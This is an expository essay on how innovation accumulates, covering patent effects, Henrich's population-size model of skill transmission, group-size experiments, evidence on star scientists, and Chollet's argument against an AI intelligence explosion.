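The evidence for slower progress is better, but some of it may show only that researchers changed topics. A biologist who could not freely use a Celera gene might have worked on a public one instead, so some of the 20–30% of work that Williams found missing may have been done on other genes. The same applies to Furman and Stern, who also tracked particular materials. Iaria and colleagues tracked scientists and still found a decline, which could not have come from chemists switching topics and doing equally good work.

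This comparison might still overstate the total loss. The number of Nobel nominations is limited, so if scientists who had relied on foreign work received fewer, their colleagues may have received more, much as the Soviet émigrés took the places of some Americans. New scientific terms have no such limit, so their decline is harder to explain without a real slowdown.

### Paying for the first invention

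Letting inventors refuse to share may still be justified, because somebody has to pay for the first invention and an exclusive right is one way to fund it. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Scotchmer (1991) pointed out that rewarding inventors is harder when inventions build on one another, because the law has to reward the first inventor for the foundation and still leave enough reward for whoever improves on it.

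Suppose a first invention costs £10 million to develop and earns £5 million on its own. It makes possible a second invention, by someone else, that costs £4 million and earns £12 million. Together they cost £14 million and earn £17 million, so both are worth making. But if the second inventor pays nothing, the first inventor loses £5 million and will not start. If the first can demand £9 million, the second will not start. Any payment between £5 million and £8 million works, provided the two can agree on one before they know what the inventions will earn, which Hornblower and Watt did not do.

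*How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017) separates three effects that we would need to measure: what other researchers learn because a patent makes the invention public, how much the prospect of a patent encourages new inventions, and how existing patents affect later work. The evidence on the third effect is now fairly good for human genes, and it is more favourable to patents than the Celera result would suggest. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) summarises earlier studies as finding that patents and similar rights might deter 30% or more of later innovation, though most of those studies relied on indirect measures such as citations.

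Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, tracked later research and commercial investment in genes named in American patent applications. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so comparing them with all other genes would be misleading. The study instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. It also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make an application's success partly a matter of luck. By either method, gene patents had no important effect on later innovation on average.

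The difference from Celera may arise because patented inventions are published, whereas Celera sold access to its data under contract. If so, hiding knowledge does more harm than requiring permission to use it, at least in genetics.

Sampat and Williams's result makes patents look less harmful, but it does not show that patents lead to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made. Bessemer did earn a fortune from his steel patents. But in a study Nuvolari cites of inventions at London's Great Exhibition of 1851, American machinery was the industry that patented most, and only 36% of its inventions were patented. Inventors can also be paid in other ways. Gallini and Scotchmer discuss prizes and research contracts in *Intellectual Property* (2002), and the cotton manufacturers who used Gilmour's unpatented loom collected $1,500 to thank him.

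## Population size and the transmission of skills

After 1800, Cornish mine owners let their engines run down, but the county's engineers still knew how to build them. Over thousands of years, though, a small population might lose a skill completely. Researchers who study cultural evolution, or how skills and customs change as people learn them from one another, think this has happened more than once. They argue that the number of people in contact with one another limits both the difficulty of the technologies a society can keep and how fast it invents new ones.

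### Ratchets and collective brains

For Tomasello's ratchet to work, somebody has to improve a technique, and other people have to copy the improvement accurately enough to preserve it until somebody improves it again. He thinks many animals can improve techniques, and that humans are unusual mainly in how accurately they copy improvements, because they imitate closely and teach.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the field, gave a reason why copying should improve skills as well as preserve them. Learners tend to copy whoever is most skilled or successful, so a useful variation can spread even if it began as a mistake.

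Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, apply this to invention in general. They compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons, and argue that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. New ideas come from luck, from combining existing ideas and from small improvements. The rate of innovation depends on how many people each person can learn from, how accurately people copy, and how much their behavior varies. On this view, someone who looks like a lone genius is usually a person who happened to bring together ideas that had been separate.

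Muthukrishna and Henrich rely on examples for much of their support, such as penicillin, vulcanised rubber, and Newton and Leibniz's calculus. They acknowledge that they had no systematic analysis of a random set of innovations, so their examples have the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list. An earlier model by Henrich explains more precisely why population size should matter.

### Henrich's model

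Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives each person a score for some skill, such as how straight an arrow shaft they can make. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most of them do worse than this master, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. Three quantities determine what happens next:

- N is the number of people who learn from one another. It can be larger than a single band, if bands often meet, and smaller than the whole population, if only some people practise the skill.
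- α is how far below the master a copier is most likely to end up. It is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching.
- β is how widely the copiers' results are spread.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Because of that tail, the average copier does a little better than the most likely result and ends up at the master's level minus α plus 0.577β. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes with the Gumbel curve.)

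The best of the N copiers is on average β × ln N above the average copier, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm appears because, far out in the tail, a result that is better by another β is about 2.7 times as rare, so it takes about 2.7 times as many copiers to expect one. Going from 10 copiers to 100 therefore improves the best result by 2.3β, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only another 2.3β.

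Putting the two steps together, the new master differs from the old one by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The next generation copies the new master, so the average skill changes by this amount in every generation. It stays the same when ln N = α/β − 0.577, which gives a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 people. A larger group improves the skill, and a smaller one gradually loses it. The table gives the change per generation in units of β.

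| Number of learners | α/β = 5 | α/β = 7 | α/β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +4.1 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Critical number | 83 | 616 | 4,550 |

If a pool of 5,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, the two easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, while the hardest one starts to decay. Henrich illustrates this with ratios of 7 and 9 and a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. His graph shows the harder skill still improving slowly at 4,000, but his equation gives a slight decline. This slip does not affect the argument.

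Lowering α/β by one divides the critical population by 2.7, so better teaching or clear written instructions can substitute for a great many people. This may be how a single line of teachers and pupils in Kerala preserved Mādhava's series for π for generations. In the model, copying errors that make everyone worse raise α and do harm, but errors that make people differ raise β and help, because the next generation can copy those who happened to do better. Tomasello's emphasis on accurate copying addresses only the harmful kind.

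With α and β fixed, the equation implies that a skill rises or falls forever. Henrich instead supposes that a group whose skill is declining shifts to simpler techniques, which have a lower α, until it reaches one it can maintain. He did not measure α or β for any real tool, and hoped that experimental archaeologists would. Without such measurements, the model can explain why a population lost a difficult skill but cannot predict which skills are at risk. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) also argues that the model, which critics call the treadmill, works as claimed only if one assumes implausibly high skill levels.

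### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that rising seas covered between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By his account, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

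The archaeological record suggests that some of this difference came from loss. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones a little earlier. During the same period, stone tools became smaller and finer. The model allows for this combination, since a smaller pool of learners can still improve an easy skill while losing a hard one.

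Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He counts only adults of one sex, because men and women did different work, and leaves out older people. This gives 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill, enough to maintain skills with a difficulty (α/β) of up to about 7.4. If the islanders had earlier belonged to a pool of learners ten times as large, that limit would have been about 9.7. Isolation would then have endangered only skills between these two values, because easier ones were safe and harder ones could not have lasted on the mainland either.

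Other researchers have proposed that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these were not worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replies by comparing them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who ate similar food in a similar but colder place. The Fuegians fished, wore sewn capes and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also cites the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose inhabitants seem to have lost the seaworthy canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived, although they had the materials to build more.

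Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute most of this. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and making bark canoes, all of which seem harder. If they kept these skills, a shortage of skilled people to copy is a poor explanation for why they gave up bone points. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

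This objection considerably weakens the Tasmanian example. Henrich's longer list is of things the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed", and the archaeological evidence supports far fewer losses than the list suggests. Even whether they once fished is uncertain, because one archaeologist thinks the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that never having had nets or fishhooks would be just as puzzling. But if mainlanders invented some of these tools after the sea rose, the difference would fit Kremer's idea that larger populations invent more, rather than Henrich's that they lose fewer skills. In their reply to critics, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.

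Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model itself, because people in small societies seem to learn most skills from their parents, not from the best practitioner. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or whatever most people do, a larger population gains no advantage. Henrich and colleagues have a better answer to this objection. They reply that the original paper already covers a mixture of ways of learning. If learners copy the most skilled person 10% of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change at a tenth of the speed, but the critical population is the same. The effect disappears only if nobody ever copies the best. They add that in the field studies people learn first from their parents and later from anyone noticeably better, as when the Aka of central Africa learn from great hunters.

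Vaesen and colleagues also object that a group that gets worse at a skill doesn't have to abandon it. If people who caught 100 fish a day with nets now catch only 90, they could practise more, trade, or accept the smaller catch. The model has no term for such choices. This objection doesn't depend on whether people copy their parents.

### Toolkits elsewhere

Comparing many places can reduce the uncertainty of relying on a single island. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing equipment on ten Pacific island groups at about the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and scored each for complexity. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scored 1, and a baited crab trap with 16 working parts, which scored 16. Islands with more people had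 more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. The number of kinds ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people.

Ten cases is a small sample, and better fishing tools might also have increased the population by feeding more people. However, islands suit this test because people on a continent can learn from neighbours outside the population being counted. Kline and Boyd also recorded whether each group had much or little contact with others.

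*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, by the anthropologist Dwight Read, draws on the same kind of evidence and argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support Henrich's model. The main rival explanation is risk. Where a food source is likely to fail, people gain more from specialised tools with many parts, so toolkits should depend on the environment rather than on the number of people.

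Results seem to differ between hunter-gatherers and food producers. In a sample of 40 small farming and herding societies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Risk had no significant effect once population was included in the analysis. *Tool use as adaptation* reports that the same research group found risk to be the better predictor for hunter-gatherers in North America.

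Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause. Only two, the Pacific study and one of food producers, found that population mattered. Even these two may have measured the effect of specialisation instead, since larger societies can support full-time specialists. A village with one full-time blacksmith has fewer people working iron than a village where everyone dabbles in it, but it probably has better ironwork.

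Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used the wrong population size. In the model, N is the number of people who share information, and hunter-gatherers often learn from a wide network beyond their own group, so a census of one group could be far too low. This is a fair reading of the model. But if anyone can explain a negative result by supposing unrecorded contact, the theory becomes very hard to refute, so a convincing test has to estimate contact before looking at the tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that population might predict toolkits better among food producers.

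Modern cities provide many more cases. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite findings that larger cities produce more patents per person, and take this as a sign that more contact yields more combinations of ideas. But inventors also move to big cities, which may explain part of the difference.

### Experiments on group size

In a laboratory, researchers can set group size directly. *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players first saw how to make a simple tool (an arrowhead) and a complicated one (a fishing net). After each attempt, they could learn from others in their group. Knowledge deteriorated less in larger groups, which also improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep both.

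*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that varied the number of people each learner could copy. In the first, participants had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then leave advice for the next "generation". Over ten generations, skill rose substantially when each learner had material from five predecessors, but not when each had it from only one. Learners relied most on the best of the five but also borrowed from the next best, which Henrich's model does not include. In the second experiment, which began with experts at tying knots, skill fell faster and to a lower level among learners with fewer people to copy.

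These experiments support the mechanism, since only the number of people to learn from differed. They cannot show that 4,000 people were too few to sustain a particular craft. The skills took minutes to learn, whereas an apprentice bow-maker has years to practise and can keep asking the master questions.

Having more people to copy does not always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people folded paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations with one predecessor but not with two or four, even though the larger groups had better planes available to copy. The extra planes may have overloaded people's working memory, so that they copied less selectively. People working alone improved about as much as those with one predecessor, which suggests that this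 task depended mostly on trial and error. Henrich's model allows for something similar, because in it a small population can sustain a skill that people can work out for themselves.

A group's technological progress depends on how its members are connected as well as on its size. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, compared groups of equal size, some in which everyone could see everyone else's work and some in which people had only partial contact. In the fully connected groups, people quickly copied whoever was ahead, so they all pursued much the same solution. Partly connected groups kept several approaches going and later combined them into complex solutions that no fully connected group found.

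Henrich's equation cannot produce this result, because a larger N is always better in it. The equation has one scale of skill and no separate paths that might later be combined. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there must be an optimal amount of contact, but they expect real societies to gain from more of it, because real social networks are far sparser than those in a laboratory. That may be true of a whole country, but it is less obviously true of a small research field whose members all read the same papers.

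### Whether improvers need to understand

In the collective-brain account, people can improve a technology by copying what works, without knowing why it works. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants had a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and tried to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each person saw the previous person's last settings and the resulting speeds.

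The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two differently weighted wheels would be faster. In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not improve understanding, and they tended to make the next person focus on one of the two physical effects involved and neglect the other.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* concludes from such results that solutions can accumulate without people understanding why they work, and that large leaps usually come from luck and recombination. The ironmasters of Cleveland fit this description well, since they reduced their use of coke without knowing which of their changes were responsible.

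The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) argue instead, in *The elephant in the room*, that cumulative technology depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another. Humans use this ability both to improve tools and to understand tools that others have made. Learning from others still matters in their account, but mainly because it gives a person something to reason about. *Not by transmission alone* similarly criticizes the field for studying how inventions spread much more than where they come from.

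Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) then repeated part of the wheel experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. The wheels again improved along the chains, but this time people's understanding did too. This weakens the claim that people learned nothing about how the wheel worked. It doesn't show that understanding caused the wheels to improve, because someone who inherits a fast wheel might learn from it why it is fast. To test whether understanding causes improvement, an experiment would have to change how well people can reason about a device while giving them the same designs to copy.

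Henrich's model is compatible with both accounts. Reasoning lets a learner correct some of the errors of copying, which lowers α. If reasoning usually let learners surpass their teacher, α would be negative, and a skill would improve in a population of any size. Henrich considers this rare outside the simplest skills. He argues that within a few generations people make the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only the unintuitive ones. Neither wheel experiment tests this argument, because the participants had never seen the device before and all the easy improvements were still available.

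## What exceptional individuals add

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a society invents the way a brain thinks. If so, losing one person, however able, should have little effect on invention. Several researchers have tested something close to this by studying what happened after eminent scientists died or lost their posts. They find real effects, but it is often unclear whether science as a whole lost anything or only the people near those scientists did.

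### Large inventions and small ones

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr gives individuals an important role in macroinventions, which introduce a radically new idea without clear precedent. One example is the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon of 1783. He distinguishes macroinventions from microinventions, such as the taller furnaces in Cleveland, which improve, adapt or cheapen a technique that people already use.

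Mokyr thinks microinventions come mostly from deliberate search and experience on the job, so economic conditions explain them fairly well. Economic conditions explain macroinventions poorly, and he thinks these depend more on individual genius and luck. Each kind needs the other, because improvements to an old technique eventually bring diminishing returns, and a new technique is rarely much use until many people have improved it.

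The balloon is a good example for Mokyr because it needed only cloth, paper and fire. Europeans had had these for centuries, so a lack of materials does not explain why nobody had flown in one before. But people in China had long sent up small paper lanterns by the same principle, so the balloon had a precedent of sorts. Deciding which inventions count as macroinventions takes a lot of judgement, and a historian who already believes in genius may find more of them.

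### The most productive few

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. He found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. If 1,000 authors write one paper each, the law predicts 250 authors with two papers, 111 with three and 10 with ten. If nobody writes more than 100, there are about 1,635 authors and 5,190 papers in total. The 95 authors with ten or more papers are 6% of all authors but write 45% of the papers.

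Influence may be even more concentrated. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) cites a 1972 study by Jonathan and Stephen Cole for the view that only a tiny minority of scientists advance science through their published research.

However, none of this shows that the work would have gone undone without them. If the runner who wins most races stayed at home, others would win them. A large gap in output also doesn't require a large gap in ability. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, argued in 1957 that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, from choosing a good problem to responding to criticism. In his model these abilities multiply, so someone who is 50% better at each would be 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as productive. Success also brings money and assistants. In the life sciences, the head of a laboratory is normally the last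 author on its papers, so a long publication list partly reflects the size of the laboratory.

### When a star scientist dies

The best test would remove a scientist and leave everything else the same. A sudden death comes fairly close, because neither the scientist nor the colleagues can plan for it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed these scientists' 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own star collaborator had not died.

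After the death, the coauthors' output, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal, fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. The fall was about 5% when papers written with the star were excluded. The decline became clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. When Azoulay and colleagues assigned imaginary dates of death to the comparison group, they found no effect. Each star had an average of 47 of these coauthors, so if all 47 produced equal amounts, an 8% fall would equal the entire output of nearly four of them.

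The drop could have occurred because the coauthors lost a partner with skills they needed, a patron who helped them get grants, or a source of ideas. Each explanation predicts that a different group of coauthors should see the largest drop.

| What the star provided | Who should lose most | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Close or recent collaborators | Slightly larger losses, well within the margin of error |
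| Money and contacts | Former trainees, and coauthors of stars with ties to funding panels or many parts of the field | No clear difference |
| Ideas | Coauthors working on the most similar topics | A fall of about 17%, against 6% for the rest |
| Ideas | Coauthors of the most cited stars | A fall of about 11%, against 3% for the rest |

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost ideas. Other findings fit this conclusion. On average, nine years had passed since a coauthor last published with the star, so most were not relying on the star for a current project. Coauthors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and losing an especially well-funded star made no clear difference.

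The evidence against patronage is weaker than the table may suggest. The estimates for funding ties and former trainees are too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the average fall. Azoulay and colleagues also say they cannot rule out help from stars who had influence with journal editors. Even the result for similar topics has another possible explanation. If a topic becomes less fashionable when its best-known advocate dies, researchers working on it will have more trouble getting into leading journals, whether or not they have run short of ideas.

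The study also follows only the star's collaborators. If their output fell while other researchers took up the same questions, the field might have lost very little.

### Newcomers to the field

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examines how a star's death affects the rest of the field. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win when their opponents die. It covers 452 stars who had died, about half of them after a long illness. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the star's last five years, an algorithm picked out other papers on the same subject, and these made up a small field. The study compared 3,076 such fields with about 31,000 fields whose stars were still alive.

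Papers by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers, so the rise outweighs the fall. In a field with 100 papers a year, the collaborators' 11 would drop to about 9 and the other 89 would rise to about 97. That makes 105 or 106 papers, although a total increase this small could be due to chance. (The counts leave out the star's own papers.)

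The additional papers came largely from people who had done little or no work in the field before. They worked on the field's central questions but relied on more recent work from outside it, and mostly did not build on the star's own papers. The increase was greatest among very highly cited papers.

So a star may have been keeping these people out, but probably not by refusing them money or space in journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Most of the growth occurred in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. The growth seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the field's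 funding, though many of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their positions "a bit too long". In the published paper they are more cautious, noting that a dominant figure might help a young field by giving people shared methods and assumptions. The newcomers wrote more in the star's field but less elsewhere, so their total output did not rise. The fields that grew most were ones where the star's work had been losing momentum, so the study provides little evidence about what stars contributed in their best years.

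The clearest effect of losing a star was therefore on what other people worked on, and such an effect can last for decades. Clancy quotes Borjas and Doran on the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who developed important results in probability from the 1930s and attracted gifted students to Moscow, including the teenage Vladimir Arnold. America had no such pair, and its mathematicians did far less in the subfields these two opened up than the size of the profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, stumped by a problem for 20 years, asked everyone in America who might help before turning to a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had worked extensively on such problems. This is one case, and Soviet mathematics differed from American mathematics in many other ways, but the gap in these subfields is hard to explain only by the number of mathematicians in each country.

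### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and politically suspect civil servants, including university professors. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals to study what universities lose when good scientists leave. Some departments lost a much larger share of their staff than others. Göttingen, which had one of the best mathematics departments in the world, lost more than half its mathematics professors, while some universities lost none.

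Losing good professors hurt doctoral students. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) estimated that a mathematics department one standard deviation better than average raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. But his *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that professors who kept their posts did not become less productive when their department lost good colleagues. This fits the finding that coauthors at the same institution as a star scientist who died did no worse than the star's other coauthors. Students seem to need personal contact to learn tacit knowledge, whereas established scientists can get ideas by letter.

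Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the effects of the dismissals and Allied bombing on scientific output. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower for decades. When a department lost 10% of its buildings, its output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Losing star scientists did the most harm, because they attract other good scientists.

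These are losses to a university. Science as a whole may have lost much less, since many of the dismissed professors kept working abroad. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimated that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States, mostly because inventors new to those fields took them up. Borjas and Doran found much less benefit when Soviet mathematicians arrived sixty years later, perhaps because university posts, unlike patents, are limited in number. Both the star deaths and the dismissals suggest that eminent people draw others towards a subject or a place, but we can't tell from either how many discoveries would never have happened without those people.

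### Ability before a career begins

Eminent scientists have usually had years of good funding and good colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of their output comes from ability. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measures ability before careers begin, using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. It traces all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians.

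Among participants from the same country and year, each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement best. Gold medallists were also fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from top-ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Fewer than ten people in the sample won a Fields Medal, so this ratio is a rough estimate.

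Agarwal and Gaule tested whether doing well in the contest itself creates opportunities by comparing people who had just reached the score for a medal, or for a better one, with people who had just missed it. They detected no benefit from the medal itself, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect on publications of about 15% in either direction.

Agarwal and Gaulé found that people with higher scores prove more theorems, but their study cannot show whether somebody else would have proved the same ones later. It therefore supports the published abstract, which calls talented teenagers "especially capable" of creating new ideas, but not the 2019 draft, which called this ability "irreplaceable".

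Agarwal and Gaule also found that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. By the paper's estimates, this gap is about the same as the one between two people who scored 12 points apart, which is a large difference in a contest where the average score is 16. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that worse universities and a lack of money may be responsible, but also that some of these contestants may care less about mathematics, train harder for the contest or prefer better-paid careers. If universities and money are the main reason, even extremely gifted people depend heavily on the shared inputs.

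### Small teams and disruption

People who think individuals matter sometimes point to research on team size. Although papers by teams attract more citations than papers by individuals, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, argue that citations miss something important. They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products with an index devised by Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, which measures whether later work cites a paper in place of its predecessors or along with them:

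D = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. D ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the paper has completely displaced its sources.

As teams grew from one person to 50, papers dropped by 70 percentiles in the ranking by D, patents by 30 and software by 50. Wu, Wang and Evans conclude that small teams tend to open up new directions and large ones to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, which counts against reading the result as evidence for exceptional individuals.

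An important paper can have a low score. Wolfgang Ketterle's 1995 experiment on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that theorists had predicted 70 years earlier, earned him a share of a Nobel Prize, but it scores very low because people who cite it usually cite earlier work too. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin applied the index to papers by newcomers who entered a field after one of its star scientists died. These papers were often very highly cited but did not radically disrupt the field.

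A more serious criticism is that D depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing any particular one of its references. With 10 references, 18% of later papers will cite at least one of them. With 50 references, 64% will. Ignoring k, D falls from 0.63 to −0.27, even though the paper is no less original. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reanalysed the data with this problem in mind and found that the relationship between D and team size was very small, and became positive for teams of eight or more. Until researchers settle this dispute, we can infer little from team size about what individuals add.

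### Individuals at the margin

In his essay *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the technology entrepreneur Florent Crivello asks why so few of us achieve anything noteworthy if we all stand on the shoulders of giants. His example is Einstein, who worked out special relativity as a patent clerk, while many physicists had more time, better libraries and more colleagues to talk to. Crivello accepts that everyone relies on what others have already produced, but thinks civilisation advances about as fast as its fastest member, because one person can open the frontier to everybody else. Einstein's later theory of gravity would be a stronger example because it had fewer rivals, whereas Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity.

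Crivello's view is compatible with most of what historians say about prerequisites. The shared stock of tools and knowledge determines which discoveries are possible, and individuals affect which of those discoveries get made and when. Suppose a discovery is within reach and the people in the field have a 5% chance of making it each year, so that it takes them 20 years on average. If an exceptional person joins them and raises the yearly chance to 20%, the average wait falls to five years. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can then benefit from the discovery 15 years earlier on average. But if a necessary part does not exist yet, the chance is zero no matter who is working on it.

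On this view, individuals matter most when they work on problems that few others are working on, which fits the low rates of rediscovery for ordinary ideas. Newton would have mattered less than his reputation suggests, because Leibniz independently developed calculus soon after him.

This is probably right, but it leaves open how large an individual's effect is. Both studies of star scientists' deaths come from the life sciences, where most research extends a settled framework, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics. We have no comparable test for the rare discoveries where one person might matter most. An individual's addition is also harder to separate from the shared stock over long periods, because it becomes part of that stock. If Kolmogorov's choice of subject influenced two generations of mathematicians,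 his contribution grew over time, and it seems wrong to call it marginal.

This view also doesn't explain what makes someone exceptional. Knowing more is evidently not enough. Crivello quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on a very clever colleague at Bell Labs who read everything and could supply a reference on any subject. Hamming predicted that no effect would ever be named after this colleague, because he read too much. Being good at solving problems is not enough either. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, participants' score, country and year together account for only about 14% of the variation in how much mathematics they went on to publish.

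## Two arguments about a machine that improves itself

Even the most gifted scientists start from tools and knowledge that other people supplied. Some writers expect the same of any machine, however intelligent, and conclude that AI can improve only as part of the civilisation around it. Others think a machine could escape this limit, because one system could contain the knowledge that humans have to divide among many people.

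### Chollet on civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted much of the essay and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued against the idea that a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at solving problems, would set off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

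Chollet thinks this story treats intelligence as something inside a brain that an engineer could increase without changing anything else. He argues that it also depends on a body, an upbringing and a surrounding culture. Children who grow up outside human society, he writes, do not develop human intelligence and cannot learn language later. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few difficult problems. People with exceptional IQs today do not solve major problems in proportion to their scores. He concludes that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit us.

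Chollet then applies this to AI. Billions of people, with their books, computers and mathematics, may eventually build an AI more intelligent than any one of them. But that AI could no more build a better AI by itself than any of us could. It would contribute to civilisation, and civilisation would go on improving AI, as it already does.

Chollet also argues that such feedback loops do not lead to explosive growth. Better manufacturing robots help to make better robots, and investors earn returns on their returns, but other parts of the system become bottlenecks. As scientific knowledge grows, for example, researchers spend longer in training and put more effort into communicating. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and that science as a whole progresses at a roughly constant rate.

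His recent work is more ambitious about self-improvement than the essay might suggest. According to Summify's machine-written summary of an interview, he thinks human-level AI could arrive as early as 2030 and might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base. His laboratory, Ndea, aims for recursive self-improvement with less human involvement. The Decoder describes a planned system that adds each new abstraction it discovers to a library for use on later problems.

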